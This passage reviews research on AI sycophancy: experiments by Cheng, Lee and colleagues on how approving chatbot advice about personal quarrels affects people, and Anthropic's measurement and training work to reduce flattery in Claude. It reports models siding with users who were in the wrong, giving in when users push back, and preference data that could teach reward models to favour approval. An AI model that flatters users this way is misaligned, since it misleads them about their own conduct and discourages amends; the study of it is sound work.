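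### Experiments with flattering advice

An experiment can supply the comparison that the Claude ratings lack. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,405 Americans to advice that either approved or disapproved of how someone had behaved in a personal conflict.

The researchers first checked how often real assistants approve of what users have done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster was. Eleven AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Reddit users can be wrong, but the researchers got similar results when they used paid workers' judgements instead.

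In two of the three experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a single reply. One of the two also varied whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

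| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel | Imagined quarrel, human or AI adviser | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approving replies made participants surer that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to apologise or change, yet participants rated these replies as better advice. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

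The preference for approval was modest but large enough for a reward model to learn. Going by the margin of error, ratings of quality in the live chats typically varied by about 1.4 points from person to person. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one with the approving chatbot would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time.

The main weakness is that nobody received balanced advice. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chats had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that condemned them. They might have rated a balanced chatbot as highly as the flattering one, in which case a company could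 reduce flattery without losing approval.

This gap is hard to fill because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. But a reply that credits the user with good intentions and explains why their sister was upset isn't neutral, and it would be well worth testing.

The live chats also provide weaker evidence of harm than the imagined quarrels. The researchers deliberately asked people to recall ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined quarrels at least came with an independent verdict that the person had behaved badly. All three experiments measured people's views immediately afterwards, and someone who felt vindicated might still have apologised the next day.

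The results support the idea that people have trouble detecting this kind of harm. In the earlier version, participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the approving chatbot as when describing the critical one. Participants trusted the adviser less and rated its advice lower when they knew it was an AI than when they thought it was human, but its approval affected their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

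### Using the ratings to find flattery

Anthropic has since used rated conversations to look for sycophancy, without treating a thumbs-up as proof of a good answer. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what to do about something in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

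Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%). When an Alexa user rephrased a request for a song, Alexa had probably made a mistake. A user who objects to Claude's opinion of their quarrel may also be correcting a mistake, or may want a different verdict. If a company treated every objection as evidence of a bad answer, it would teach its assistant to give in.

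Anthropic's team identified how people pushed back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a flood of one-sided detail, and created artificial conversations based on these patterns. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution. The designers thus relied on users' behaviour to find where training was needed and on their own judgement to decide which answers to reward.

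Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on real conversations that people had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The model had to continue each conversation as if it had written the sycophantic replies itself. On relationship questions, it was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic admits that much else had changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training. The comparison would also have favoured Opus 4.7 if most of the conversations were ones in which Opus 4.6 had been sycophantic.

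The test doesn't show whether franker advice leaves people better off, because another Claude model did the grading and nobody knew how the users' quarrels turned out. Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they receive guidance. Interviews could reach someone who regretted sending a message and never went back to the chat. They would be less useful with someone who still holds a false belief that Claude encouraged, since that person would probably praise the advice again.
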